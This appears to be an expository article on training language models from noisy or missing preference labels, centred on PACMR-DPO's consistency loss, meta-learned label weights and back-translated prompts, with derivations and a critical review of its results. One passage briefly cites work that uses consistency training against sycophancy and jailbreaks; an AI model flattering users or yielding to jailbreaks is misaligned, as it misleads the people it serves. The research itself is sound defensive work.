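# Training a model to give the same judgement on a rewritten prompt when preference labels are unavailable

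## Preference labels, and what can replace them

Consistency training is a family of methods for training a model on unlabelled examples. A developer alters an input in a way that should not change the right answer, then trains the model to make the same prediction on both versions. Researchers developed the idea on images and short texts and have since applied it to large language models, where the input is a prompt and the alteration is a rewording. The prediction is often a preference, meaning a judgement about which of two responses to the prompt is better.

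The usual way to teach a language model such preferences is to ask people. An annotator reads a prompt, such as a request to summarise a forum post, along with two candidate summaries, and picks the better one. The prompt and its two candidate responses are called a preference pair, and the record of the annotator's choice is the preference label. A model can write two responses to any prompt in seconds, but a person has to label each pair, and the label can be wrong.

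### Why labels run short and go wrong

Cost is the most obvious reason for missing labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training models from human judgements, lists the expense and logistics of collection as one of the two main challenges with preference data. The other is that developers need labels on responses from the model they are training. These labels go out of date because the old pairs resemble the model's output less and less as it changes, and someone has to pay for new ones.

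Many errors in preference labels are systematic, so buying more labels would not remove them. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), annotators favour longer answers because length looks like helpfulness, they favour fluent but false answers, and their standards drift over time. Random errors average out over thousands of pairs, but the model learns a consistent preference for length.

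Annotators also contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases in two datasets of human scores, PRISM and PluriHarms, where one person rated two very similar prompts. It counts a conflict when the two scores differ by at least 15 points. The median annotator had conflicting scores in more than half of these cases in PRISM and roughly a third in PluriHarms. Similar prompts are not paraphrases, so some conflicts may be sound judgements about a real difference. Still, human labels often lack the consistency across wordings that consistency training tries to teach a model.

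Agreement between different people is moderate. *TaP* (2025), which describes a framework for generating preference data automatically, reports that human annotators agreed with one another on close to 80% of 300 random samples, above the 60–75% it gives for comparison. Language models used as annotators agreed with the humans about as often or more, up to 90.33%, and with one another more than 90% of the time. This suggests they could substitute for human annotators, although models that learned from similar text may agree because they share the same mistakes.

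*Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on research that traces some disagreement over preference labels to ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differing values, rather than to mistakes. For example, one user may like a terse answer that annoys another. A label that records only the winner can't represent this disagreement, which is one reason to describe a preference by a probability.

### From a label to a loss

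The standard formula for that probability is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that only the difference between two scores matters:

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1, and 0 to 1/2.

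Developers used to fit a separate reward model to predict these scores, and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model write high-scoring responses without drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip both steps. For the best possible solution π of that reinforcement-learning problem, the score obeys

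r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, far too expensive to compute in practice. But Z depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the scores of two responses to the same prompt and it cancels. What remains is the reward gap:

u = β log [π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to response y given x. π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually the model before preference training. The positive constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The gap u is positive when the model favours the first response more than the reference does. σ(u) is the model's predicted probability that people prefer the first response.

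Suppose training has doubled the probability of the first response and halved that of the second. With β = 0.1, a common setting, u is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, and σ(u) is about 0.53, a slight preference for the first response. Training can easily produce larger gaps, because the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its words and can change by a large factor.

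Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises −log σ(u) when the first response is labelled better and −log σ(−u) when the second is, averaged over the labelled pairs. Each pair's update has a weight that grows the more the model's ordering contradicts the label. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight. But the weight also gives a wrong label more influence when the model already orders the pair correctly. If the first response is better and σ(u) = 0.9, a correct label produces an update with a weight of 0.1, while a flipped label produces one in the wrong direction with a weight of 0.9.

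### The true risk and where it is lowest

Let η be the probability that people truly prefer the first response of a given pair. If one could draw true labels for that pair again and again, a fraction η would pick the first response, and the average loss would be

−η log σ(u) − (1 − η) log σ(−u)

This is the true risk on one pair; averaged over the whole population of pairs, it is the true risk of the model. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, work out its minimum in a few lines. The slope of −log σ(u) is −(1 − σ(u)), and the slope of −log σ(−u) is σ(u). Weighting the two by η and 1 − η gives

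−η(1 − σ(u)) + (1 − η)σ(u) = σ(u) − η

The second derivative, σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), is positive everywhere, so the curve has a single lowest point. It lies where the slope is zero, at σ(u) = η, which is the same as

u = log(η / (1 − η))

The ideal model therefore reports the odds. If three people in four would prefer the first response, the best gap is log 3, about 1.1, and pushing u higher makes the risk worse. If people split evenly, the best gap is zero. (At η = 1 there is no finite best gap: the loss keeps falling as u grows.)

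Wrong labels change this target. If the first response is labelled as preferred with probability q instead of η, DPO settles at log(q / (1 − q)). When η = 0.9, for example, the correct gap is about 2.2. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowers q to 0.74 and the learned gap to about 1.05, and flipping 40% lowers them to 0.58 and 0.32. Random flips at a rate below one half weaken the learned preference but keep its direction, while errors that mostly favour one response can reverse it.

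Nobody knows η for a real pair, which usually has one label or none. But a developer can compute the reward gap u from four probabilities, without a label. The developer can do this for the same two responses under the original prompt (the original view) and under a rewritten prompt (the rewritten view). If the rewriting keeps the meaning, η should be the same in both views. A model that predicts 0.8 in one view and 0.4 in the other is then wrong in at least one of them, and the developer can detect this without a label.

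### Consistency training and its ancestor

Early consistency training added random noise to an image, or to the inner layers of the network, and penalised the model for changing its prediction. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019; published at NeurIPS 2020) argued that the quality of the alteration mattered a great deal, and replaced noise with realistic variants of the input. For text it used back-translation: one system translates an English passage into French and another translates it back, which yields a paraphrase.

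Their training loss combines the usual loss on labelled examples with the cross-entropy between the model's predictions on each unlabelled example and its paraphrase. For a given prediction on the original, this cross-entropy is smallest when the prediction on the paraphrase matches it. They computed the original's prediction with a fixed copy of the current weights, so training could lower the penalty only by changing the prediction on the paraphrase. They also masked out examples on which the model was unsure. They state thresholds only for images, requiring a top probability above 0.8 on two small benchmarks and above 0.5 on the larger ImageNet.

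In the main result, the model classified IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. With 20 labelled reviews and a large unlabelled pool, the method reached an error rate of 4.20%, against 4.32% for an earlier system that used 25,000 labels. Much of this accuracy came from pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from raw text. The same pre-trained model with 20 labels and no consistency loss had an error rate of 6.50%. When the network started from random weights, consistency training reduced the error by more, from 43.27% to 25.23%, but the final error was much higher. On a harder task, rating Yelp reviews from one to five stars, consistency training with 2,500 labels gave an error rate of 32.08%, still worse than the 29.32% from a model trained on all 650,000 labels. Unlabelled text can also be used for continued pre-training, in which a model goes on learning from text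 close to the task. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, reports that versions of this approach beat the best semi-supervised methods of the time.

Xie and colleagues also offer a theory of why the method works, and it bears directly on what happens when labels run out. Picture every possible input as a point, with a line between two points whenever rewriting can turn one into the other. The points fall into islands. If rewriting never changes the true label, one labelled example is enough to settle a whole island. With m labelled examples, the chance of failing to infer the label of a new input is

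Σ Pᵢ (1 − Pᵢ)ᵐ

where Pᵢ is the probability that an example falls on island i. Set m to zero and the sum is exactly 1: failure is certain. In this theory agreement spreads labels and never creates them. Preference pairs make the limitation sharper, because rewriting a prompt links a pair only to other wordings of the same pair. A label on one pair can help with another only through what the model itself generalises.

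Any method of this kind has to settle five things.

1. How to rewrite the input. Back-translation is one answer. Xie and colleagues used another for sorting texts by topic, where they swapped out uninformative words and kept the keywords.
2. What serves as the target. It can be the full predicted probability on the original, a pseudo-label (a label that a model produces and training treats as true), or an entire written response.
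3. Which branch learns. Training can move both predictions towards each other, or hold one constant with a stop-gradient, as the fixed copy of the weights does.
4. Which examples count. A confidence threshold, τ, admits only those on which the model's predicted probability is high enough.
5. How to measure disagreement. Cross-entropy suits predicted probabilities; squared distance suits the numbers inside a network.

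### Three ways to be without labels

The role of agreement across rewordings depends on what the developer lacks. A developer may have a label for every pair and know that many of the labels are wrong, but have no small trusted set to check them against. PACMR-DPO, by Qu and colleagues, addresses this case. It still trains the model on the labels, and uses agreement across rewordings to help decide how far to trust each one.

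Another developer has reliable labels for some pairs and none for the rest. This setting is the closest to the IMDb experiment, where the model learns the preference from the labelled pairs and its own predictions replace the missing labels. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) describe an alternative to rewording in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*. They combine a few labelled pairs with a large pool of unpaired responses. They prove that some reward threshold separates winning from losing responses with high probability, and they use such a threshold to assign pseudo-labels.

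Sometimes there is no pair of responses either, so there is no reward gap to compute. A developer may want a chatbot to answer a factual question the same way whether or not the user first states a mistaken opinion, but have no suitable written answer to train towards. Older answers may follow guidelines that the developer has since changed, or come from a weaker model. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) use the model's own answer to the plain question as the target for the question with the opinion attached, and call the version that works on the response text Bias-Augmented Consistency Training. They acknowledge that this makes existing good behaviour more robust but teaches no new good behaviour. If the model gets the plain question wrong, its wrong answer becomes the target.

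## The consistency loss and the training loop around it

Qu and colleagues' PACMR-DPO (prompt-augmentation-consistency meta-reweighted DPO) combines a consistency loss, which needs no labels, with a training loop that uses this loss to weight the noisy labelled pairs.

### From a confident judgement to a loss

For a prompt and two candidate responses, in any order, the developer computes the reward gap u under the original prompt and converts it to a probability, σ(u). The pseudo-label is "the first response is better" if σ(u) is at least τ, and "the second response is better" if σ(u) is at most 1 − τ. The developer discards pairs with a probability between those limits.

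The developer then rewrites the prompt by translating it into Chinese and back. The two responses stay as they are, because rewriting a response could change which of the two people prefer. Under the rewritten prompt the same model has a new gap, u′, and the loss is

−log σ(u′) if the pseudo-label favours the first response

−log σ(−u′) if it favours the second

This is the ordinary DPO loss with two substitutions: the pseudo-label replaces the human label, and the rewritten prompt replaces the original.

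Suppose the gap u is 0.8 under the original prompt. The model's probability for the first response is then 0.69, which is above the threshold of τ = 0.60 that Qu and colleagues used, so the first response becomes the pseudo-label. Under the rewrite, the gap shrinks to u′ = 0.3, which gives a probability of 0.574 and a loss of −log 0.574, or 0.554. If the rewrite had reversed the model's preference, with u′ = −0.3, the loss would have been 0.854. A pair with u = 0.2 would not have counted, because its probability of 0.55 is below the threshold.

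The loss rewards confidence as well as agreement between the two views. At u′ = 0.8 their predictions are identical, but the loss is still 0.371 and keeps falling as u′ grows.

Swapping the two responses changes the sign of both u and u′ but leaves the loss unchanged. A wrong label on a pair can therefore affect the loss only indirectly, because the model making the judgement learned from the noisy labels.

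### A network that weights the labels

In PACMR-DPO, the language model learns only from the labelled pairs, through a DPO loss that gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1. The consistency loss trains a separate, much smaller network that sets those weights. The method of Xie and colleagues instead trains the language model directly on a consistency loss.

The weighting network comes from image classification. An example may have a high training loss because its label is wrong, in which case it should count for less, or because it is rare and difficult, in which case it should count for more. Earlier methods fixed the weighting rule in advance. In *Meta-Weight-Net*, Shu, Xie and colleagues (2019) learned the rule from data, using a network with one hidden layer of 100 units that took an example's loss as input and returned a weight. They trained this network so that a classifier trained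 with its weights would do well on a small, balanced set of correctly labelled images, ten per class in one experiment.

A developer with only noisy labels does not have that small set. In *DAC-MR*, Shu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) replaced it with a consistency loss, which can use unlabelled examples. In a test of learning new image categories from few examples, adding this loss to an existing method raised average accuracy over 13 datasets from 79.5% to 80.8%. On the five datasets not used in training, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 80.4%. They measured disagreement by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a distance-like quantity that is zero when two predicted distributions are the same. Qu and colleagues applied the idea to preference pairs and used the pseudo-label loss instead.

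The result is a two-level problem:

outer: choose Θ to minimise C(ω*(Θ))

inner: ω*(Θ) = the ω that minimises (1/N) Σ Vᵢ(Θ) ℓᵢ(ω)

The trainable parameters are ω for the language model and Θ for the weighting network. The DPO loss on labelled pair i is ℓᵢ, and that pair's weight is Vᵢ. N is the number of pairs, and C is the average consistency loss. Different weights produce different trained models, and the outer objective is to find weights that produce a model whose judgements stay the same when prompts are reworded.

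For each labelled pair, the weighting network takes two inputs. The first is the reward gap u, which is the preferred response's reward minus the other response's reward, so it is positive when the model's ranking matches the label. The second is the sum of the two rewards, where a response's reward is β log(π/π_ref). The network outputs a and b, and the pair's weight is σ(au + b). Training starts from a = 1 and b = 0, so the initial weight is σ(u). A pair with a gap of 0.8 starts with a weight of 0.69. If its label were flipped, the gap would be −0.8 and the weight 0.31.

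This starting rule changes DPO a good deal even before the network has learned anything. In the earlier example with σ(u) = 0.9, DPO's update size is 0.1 for a correct label and 0.9 for a flipped one, nine times as large. The initial weights multiply these by 0.9 and 0.1, so both become 0.09.

### One training step

Qu and colleagues look one step ahead, as Meta-Weight-Net does, because solving the inner problem exactly would mean training the language model to completion for every candidate set of weights. A full step of PACMR-DPO runs as follows.

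1. Take a batch of labelled pairs and compute their weights.
2. Make a trial update of the language model with those weights: ω̂(Θ) = ω − (α/N) Σ Vᵢ(Θ) ∇ℓᵢ(ω), where α is the step size and ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of pair i's loss.
3. Compute the consistency loss of the trial model on another batch, of 64 pairs, along with its gradient d.
4. Use d to update the weighting network.
5. Discard the trial update, recompute the weights with the new network, and update the language model from where it stood.

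The weighting network changes only once in every ten steps, so most steps need no trial update.

The fourth step depends on the chain rule, which gives the gradient of the consistency loss with respect to the weighting network:

−(α/N) Σ cᵢ ∇Vᵢ(Θ), where cᵢ = d · ∇ℓᵢ(ω)

The vector d is the direction in which the consistency loss rises fastest. If moving that way also raises the loss on pair i, then cᵢ is positive. Training on pair i would then tend to lower the consistency loss, so the update pushes the pair's weight up. It pushes the weight down when cᵢ is negative. Shu and colleagues likewise explained, for images, that an example's weight tends to rise when its gradient resembles the average gradient of the outer examples. Since one network sets all the weights, the update also affects the weights of all other pairs with a similar gap and reward sum.

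Computing this exactly is expensive. The trial update contains gradients, so differentiating through it requires second-order derivatives, and the computer has to keep a large record of the calculation in memory. But the only costly quantity is cᵢ, the rate at which pair i's loss changes as the parameters move along d. One can estimate a rate of change by moving a little in each direction and comparing:

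cᵢ ≈ [ℓᵢ(ω + εd) − ℓᵢ(ω − εd)] / 2ε

Qu and colleagues set ε to 0.003 in this central-difference estimate. If a pair's loss were 0.6512 at the forward point and 0.6500 at the backward one, the estimate would be 0.0012/0.006, or 0.2, and the pair's weight would tend to rise. The estimate needs two extra evaluations of the losses and no second-order derivatives. *DARTS* (2018), a method for searching over neural network designs, had used a finite-difference approximation for the same purpose.

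Qu and colleagues further reduced the computing resources needed by using LoRA, a technique that freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The vector d then has one entry for each LoRA parameter instead of one for each of the model's billions of weights. They ran their experiments on four graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each.

### Why the right weights can undo flipped labels

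The theoretical case for weighting is a theorem about what the best possible weights would achieve. Consider one pair. People truly prefer the first response with probability η, and the noisy label favours it with probability q. Let g⁺ be the weight when the label favours the first response and g⁻ the weight when it favours the second. The expected weighted loss is

−q g⁺ log σ(u) − (1 − q) g⁻ log σ(−u)

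Setting its slope to zero gives

q g⁺ (1 − σ(u)) = (1 − q) g⁻ σ(u)

and since σ(u)/(1 − σ(u)) equals eᵘ, the best gap is

u = log(q/(1 − q)) + log(g⁺/g⁻)

The first term is the distorted gap that plain DPO would learn from the flipped labels. The second term is a correction, and a suitable choice of weights can give it any value. Now suppose the outer objective is the true risk, which is lowest at log(η/(1 − η)). The best weights then move the inner solution exactly there, which requires

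g⁺/g⁻ = [η/(1 − η)] × [(1 − q)/q]

With η = 0.9 and 20% of labels flipped, q is 0.74. The true odds are 9 and the labelled odds are 2.85, so a label for the first response should count 3.16 times as much as a label for the second. With 40% flipped, the ratio rises to 6.5. Any pair of weights with the right ratio works equally well.

Qu and colleagues also write down one such pair of weights. When flips in both directions have the same probability ε, and O stands for the true odds η/(1 − η), it is

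g⁺ = ρO / (ε + (1 − ε)O) and g⁻ = ρ / (εO + 1 − ε)

where ρ is any positive constant below 1 − ε. For the example with 20% flips and ρ = 0.5, the weights are 0.61 and 0.19. The formula depends on the true odds, which nobody knows. But at the ideal solution the model's gap u equals their logarithm, and this is why the weighting network takes u as an input. During training u is only the model's current estimate, so the weights used to discount bad labels depend on a model that is still learning from those labels. The adjustable a and b are there to correct for the difference.

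The proof makes strong assumptions. Every pair must have some chance of entering both the training set and the outer set, and that chance must not depend on which response people truly prefer. It treats both sets as whole populations instead of finite samples. It also assumes that the weights are fully flexible and that the model can likewise set the gap of each pair without affecting any other, whereas a real language model changes its judgement of many pairs at once. Qu and colleagues describe the theorem as an "idealized recoverability statement".

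The theorem's assumption that the outer objective contains the true preferences is the hardest to accept, because PACMR-DPO's outer objective contains pseudo-labels, and a model can give the same wrong judgement on every rewording. The theorem therefore supports learning weights from clean labels. Whether consistency can replace those labels is a separate question, for which DAC-MR provides bounds under its own conditions.

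### Results against other noise-resistant methods

Qu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model from 2023. They used one task that involved summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR), with 92,858 training pairs, and another based on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH), with 152,124. They first gave the model ordinary fine-tuning on each task. They then swapped the winner and the loser in a random 20%, 30% or 40% of the training pairs, using the same swaps for every method, and trained for one pass over the data.

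Each trained model answered 800 test prompts. GPT-5.1 then compared every answer with the one from plain DPO, once in each order. If its verdict changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie.

The experiment compared PACMR-DPO with four existing methods. cDPO softens the labels according to the flip rate, and rDPO corrects the loss for the expected effect of flipped labels. Unlike PACMR-DPO, both received the true flip rate. Dr.DPO aims for good performance on the worst distribution near the training data, and IPO uses a different preference loss. The table gives the percentage of each method's answers that beat plain DPO's. Its last two rows show variants of PACMR-DPO, one with the weights fixed at σ(u) and one that learns them from a small clean set.

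| Method | TL;DR, 20% flipped | TL;DR, 30% | TL;DR, 40% | HH, 20% | HH, 30% | HH, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 14.13 | 11.13 | 11.00 | 18.63 | 14.38 | 13.13 |
| IPO | 10.00 | 12.50 | 11.25 | 18.13 | 15.13 | 11.50 |
| rDPO | 45.38 | 53.63 | 52.38 | 44.50 | 49.88 | 41.38 |
| Dr.DPO | 55.38 | 60.88 | 49.63 | 60.50 | 60.63 | 39.88 |
| PACMR-DPO | 61.63 | 61.13 | 61.13 | 65.13 | 74.00 | 40.63 |
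| Fixed weights | 55.00 | 61.50 | 49.38 | 62.63 | 63.88 | 37.50 |
| Clean pairs | 52.75 | 61.88 | 62.63 | 58.88 | 73.38 | 39.00 |

PACMR-DPO has the highest win rate against plain DPO in five of the six settings. In the sixth, HH at 40% noise, rDPO is slightly ahead. These win rates don't measure absolute quality, because plain DPO learned from the same flipped labels. A method's win rate can rise with the noise just because plain DPO gets worse.

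Win rate also treats a tie and a loss alike. On TL;DR at 20% noise, PACMR-DPO won 61.6% of comparisons and lost 14.0%, while Dr.DPO won 55.4% and lost 11.0%. PACMR-DPO tied less often, and both won and lost more often. Qu and colleagues also report a win-score, which is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so a score of 1 means parity with plain DPO. By this measure, PACMR-DPO's lead at 20% noise narrows to 1.476 against 1.444.

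PACMR-DPO has the highest win-score of the five methods in all six settings, but with 800 prompts, its smaller leads could be due to chance. Assuming the verdicts on two methods are independent, the 95% margin on the difference between their win-scores is roughly 0.07. PACMR-DPO's lead over the best competitor exceeds that margin in only two settings, TL;DR at 40% (1.495 against 1.411 for rDPO) and HH at 30% (1.608 against 1.440 for Dr.DPO). Its lead is 0.009 on TL;DR at 30% and 0.004 on HH at 40%.

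The margin covers only the choice of test prompts. A different random seed could also change the results, and Qu and colleagues used only one. In related work, *Learning Temporally-Aware Sample Weights for Preference Optimization* (Li, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports training models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with three seeds each, with a standard deviation between 0.3 and 0.7 points in the main test. If PACMR-DPO varied as little, its large leads would hold, but that test used different models, data and judging, so the effect of the seed on PACMR-DPO remains unknown.

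The competing methods may also have been at a disadvantage. Qu and colleagues chose τ = 0.60 by comparing three thresholds on the same win rates they report, but they ran Dr.DPO at its published setting and IPO at DPO's setting. Beating cDPO and IPO means little, because both did worse than plain DPO in every setting, with win-scores below 1.

### What the network learned

Qu and colleagues flipped the labels themselves, so they could check which pairs the network gave less weight. The next table gives the average weights they report. The last column, calculated from those averages, is the share of the total weight that still went to flipped pairs.

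| Task and share flipped | Mean weight, unflipped | Mean weight, flipped | Share of weight on flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 0.715 | 0.331 | 10% |
| TL;DR, 30% | 0.687 | 0.391 | 20% |
| TL;DR, 40% | 0.565 | 0.413 | 33% |
| HH, 20% | 0.535 | 0.386 | 15% |
| HH, 30% | 0.542 | 0.402 | 24% |
| HH, 40% | 0.519 | 0.498 | 39% |

The weights reduced the influence of flipped labels by half at best and hardly at all at worst. The separation weakened as noise increased, which is when a developer would need it most.

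However, better separation did not coincide with a larger win. PACMR-DPO's biggest lead came on HH at 30%, where the weights only reduced the flipped share from 30% to 24%. On TL;DR at 20%, where they separated the two groups best, the lead in win-score could have been due to chance. Something besides discounting flipped pairs may have contributed to the HH result.

In all settings the learned weight mostly rose with u, so the network gave more weight to labels that the model already agreed with. The reward sum mainly adjusted how steep that relation was. Weighting labels by agreement suits random flips, the only label errors Qu and colleagues tested. As long as most labels are right, the model learns the majority direction and disagrees with the flipped labels. But if annotators share an error, such as reliably favouring the longer answer, the model learns it too and agrees with the wrong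 labels, which then get high weights.

Li, Zhao and Zhang (2026) went further in *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself*, using a network that sets each pair's weight from three signals: whether the relative likelihood of the two responses fits the label, the pair's training loss, and the model's uncertainty about the words it generates. They report gains on WebGPT and Chatbot Arena, two datasets with natural human disagreement. On a version of HH with 30% training noise, the model trained with all three signals ordered 97.1% of test pairs correctly, against 95.8% for the best single signal. But their outer objective requires a small set of clean labels.

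### How much the outer signal adds

The fixed-weight row in the results table uses σ(u) as the weight throughout, which is also the weighting network's initial output. Comparing it with full PACMR-DPO shows how much training the network contributed. By win-score, the contribution was clear in two settings, TL;DR at 40% (1.495 against 1.365) and HH at 30% (1.608 against 1.494). In the other four, the difference ranged from −0.004 to 0.040. Fixed weights did about as well as Dr.DPO in all six settings.

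In theory, the fixed rule has no finite best gap in most cases, and a longer run might expose this. The rule weights the two possible labels by σ(u) and σ(−u), whose ratio is eᵘ. Substituting that ratio into the formula for the best gap gives u = log(q/(1 − q)) + u, which has no solution unless q is exactly one half. The gap would otherwise keep growing in the direction of the majority label. A learned value of a below 1 gives a finite solution, so the network has something useful to learn even when it cannot tell flipped pairs from unflipped ones.

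The clean-pairs row tests whether consistency can replace correct labels. Qu and colleagues kept the same weighting network and loop, but computed the outer loss as the ordinary DPO loss on 256 clean pairs for TL;DR and 512 for HH. To clean the pairs, they asked three language models to judge each one and reversed a label when all three rejected it. Errors that the three models shared would therefore remain.

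PACMR-DPO matched this variant. Its largest lead in win-score was 0.063, on TL;DR at 20%, and its largest deficit was 0.034, on TL;DR at 40%, so every difference was small enough to be due to chance. This is encouraging for a developer without clean data. It is weaker evidence that consistency carries as much information as true labels, because, as Qu and colleagues point out, a few hundred pairs may not represent the whole dataset.

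The clean-pairs variant beat fixed weights by more than the margin in the same two settings as PACMR-DPO did, with 1.529 against 1.365 on TL;DR at 40% and 1.590 against 1.494 on HH at 30%. Learned weights may help most in those settings whatever the outer signal, or the fixed-weight runs may have turned out badly there by chance, which would make both alternatives look better than they are. With one seed, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

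Another comparison is missing, and it would need neither clean pairs nor rewrites. Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, showed that noisy labels can train a weighting network if the outer loss has the right shape. For preference pairs, such a loss is 1 − σ(u) when the label favours the first response and σ(u) when it favours the second. The two always add up to 1, so their gradients are exact opposites. If a fraction ε of labels is flipped at random, the average gradient is

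(1 − ε)∇ℓ + ε(−∇ℓ) = (1 − 2ε)∇ℓ

where ∇ℓ is the gradient under the correct label. Random flips shrink the signal without turning it. At 40% noise a fifth of it remains, which calls for larger batches but still points the right way. On image benchmarks, Ghosh and Lan found that this did about as well as using clean examples.

Their result assumes that labels are flipped uniformly at random, which is the only kind of noise in the PACMR-DPO experiments. The noisy labels were already available and could have supplied the outer signal there. Without a comparison between consistency and the noisy labels as outer signals, one can't tell whether consistency adds any information that the labels did not already contain.

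It is also unclear how much the rewriting contributes. Qu and colleagues report no ablation that keeps the pseudo-labels and the training loop but leaves the prompt unchanged. Such a test would be pointless with DAC-MR's Kullback-Leibler loss, since identical inputs give identical predictions and a loss of zero, but it would be informative with pseudo-labels. In the worked example, scoring the pseudo-label under the original prompt gives a loss of 0.371, compared with 0.554 under the rewritten prompt, and the gradient would still favour weights that make the model more confident in its own judgements. This effect might account for some or all of the gain over fixed weights. Back-translation measurably changes the model's predictions, but that alone is not evidence that it produces better weights.

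## Rewriting the prompt without changing its meaning

The consistency loss uses the model's judgement under the original prompt as the right answer under the rewritten one. This makes sense only if people would choose between the two responses in the same way whichever version of the prompt they read. The true preference probability η must therefore be the same for a prompt x and its rewrite A(x):

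η(A(x), y₁, y₂) = η(x, y₁, y₂)

Qu and colleagues call their rewrite semantics-preserving but do not state this equal-preference condition as a formal assumption.

The condition concerns preference, which can stay the same even when a rewrite changes the prompt's meaning in a detail that matters to neither response. PACMR-DPO can also tolerate some change in η, because a pseudo-label records only which response wins and stays correct as long as η remains on the same side of one half. A loss that copies the full predicted probability needs η to stay the same.

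### How one lost word reverses a preference

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." Its two responses are "Dolphin and shark." and "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." The first is better because it names exactly two. If a rewrite drops the word "two", the second becomes a reasonable choice, since it is a full sentence and names more animals.

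Suppose people prefer the first response with probability 0.9 under the original prompt and 0.1 under the faulty rewrite. A model that judges both correctly has gaps of u = 2.2 and u′ = −2.2. The pseudo-label from the original view favours the first response, so the loss on the rewritten view is −log 0.1, or 2.30, and gradient descent pushes u′ upwards with a weight of 0.9. A model that ignores the word "two" and predicts 0.9 in both views has a loss of 0.105, so the loss favours the worse model. In PACMR-DPO, this error gives more weight to labelled pairs that make the language model less sensitive to such instructions.

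Other short phrases can have the same effect. Deleting "without" from "Explain this without jargon" changes the request, and a request for one sentence favours a different answer from a request for a full explanation. *RMGAP* (2026), a test of reward models, includes a prompt asking for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, which suits a terse, formal response, and another asking for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a longer, casual one. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a specialised reward model, averaged about 70% accuracy on this benchmark, so it often failed to pick the response that suited the prompt. A model with this weakness can give the same judgement on the original and rewritten prompts even when the rewrite has lost the request for a particular style.

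### Back-translation of the prompt alone

PACMR-DPO translates a prompt into Chinese and back. The Chinese text keeps the content but not the English wording, so the return translation has to choose the words and sentence structure again. But Chinese verbs have no tense endings and most Chinese nouns have no plural form, so the return translation has to infer tense and number from context, and "my roommates" could come back as "my roommate". This matters on TL;DR because the prompt contains the Reddit post that the responses summarise. If the rewritten post has one roommate, a summary that mentions several is now wrong, while a competing summary that doesn't mention them is unaffected.

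Qu and colleagues rewrite only the prompt, because changing the two responses might change which one people prefer. Translation might make a clumsy response more fluent or a fluent one less so, and fluency may be why people preferred one to the other. Translating the responses would also change the reward gap, which depends on the probability of each response's exact words. Since the responses stay fixed, any difference between u and u′ comes from the prompt.

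### Measuring the effect on a fixed model

Qu and colleagues checked the rewrites with a model they had trained by DPO on the original, unflipped labels. They kept this model fixed and compared its predictions in the two views on 4,380 pairs from TL;DR and 5,584 from HH.

| Task | Mean distance between predictions | Same direction, τ = 0.55 | τ = 0.60 | τ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 0.1518 | 91.08% | 94.11% | 97.83% |
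| HH | 0.0908 | 94.61% | 97.20% | 98.51% |

The distance adds the sizes of the changes in the two responses' predicted probabilities. These changes are equal in size, so the probability of the first response moved by half the distance, on average about 0.076 on TL;DR and 0.045 on HH. The other columns cover only pairs that met the confidence threshold in the original view, and give the share on which the model favoured the same response in both views.

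Training needs some distance between the views, because identical views would leave no inconsistency to correct. But if the direction often changed, either the rewrites would be altering the preference or the model's judgements would be too unstable to serve as labels. At τ = 0.60, the direction changed for about one pair in 17 in TL;DR and one in 36 in HH.

The threshold explains part of the high agreement. To reverse a prediction of 0.60, the rewrite has to shift it by more than 0.10, which is more than the average shift on either task. At τ = 0.70, the shift has to be more than 0.20.

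However, the agreement figures don't show that the rewrites kept their meaning. A model that ignores the word "two" makes the same judgement with or without it, so a rewrite that changes the meaning can still count as agreement. A model can also reverse its judgement on a rewrite that keeps the meaning, which counts as disagreement. The share of rewrites that satisfy the equal-preference condition could therefore be higher or lower than 94.11%.

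A model that ranked summaries by length alone would agree with itself almost perfectly under any rewrite, even one that replaced the post with a different post. A useful control would be to change the meaning of some prompts on purpose, for instance by removing a length limit, and see whether agreement falls. If it stayed near 94%, the original figure would be little evidence that the rewrites preserved meaning. Qu and colleagues report neither this control nor a human check of the rewrites. The labels they had could not replace these checks, because annotators gave them under the original prompts.

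### Other ways to rewrite

A developer can instead ask a language model for a paraphrase and tell it what to preserve. Wu and colleagues told Llama-3-70B-instruct to maintain the style and keep the meaning completely the same. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) requested five versions of each test question and also told the model to avoid negations, which can easily reverse a question by accident. But a paraphrasing model can still ignore its instructions or remove an important detail.

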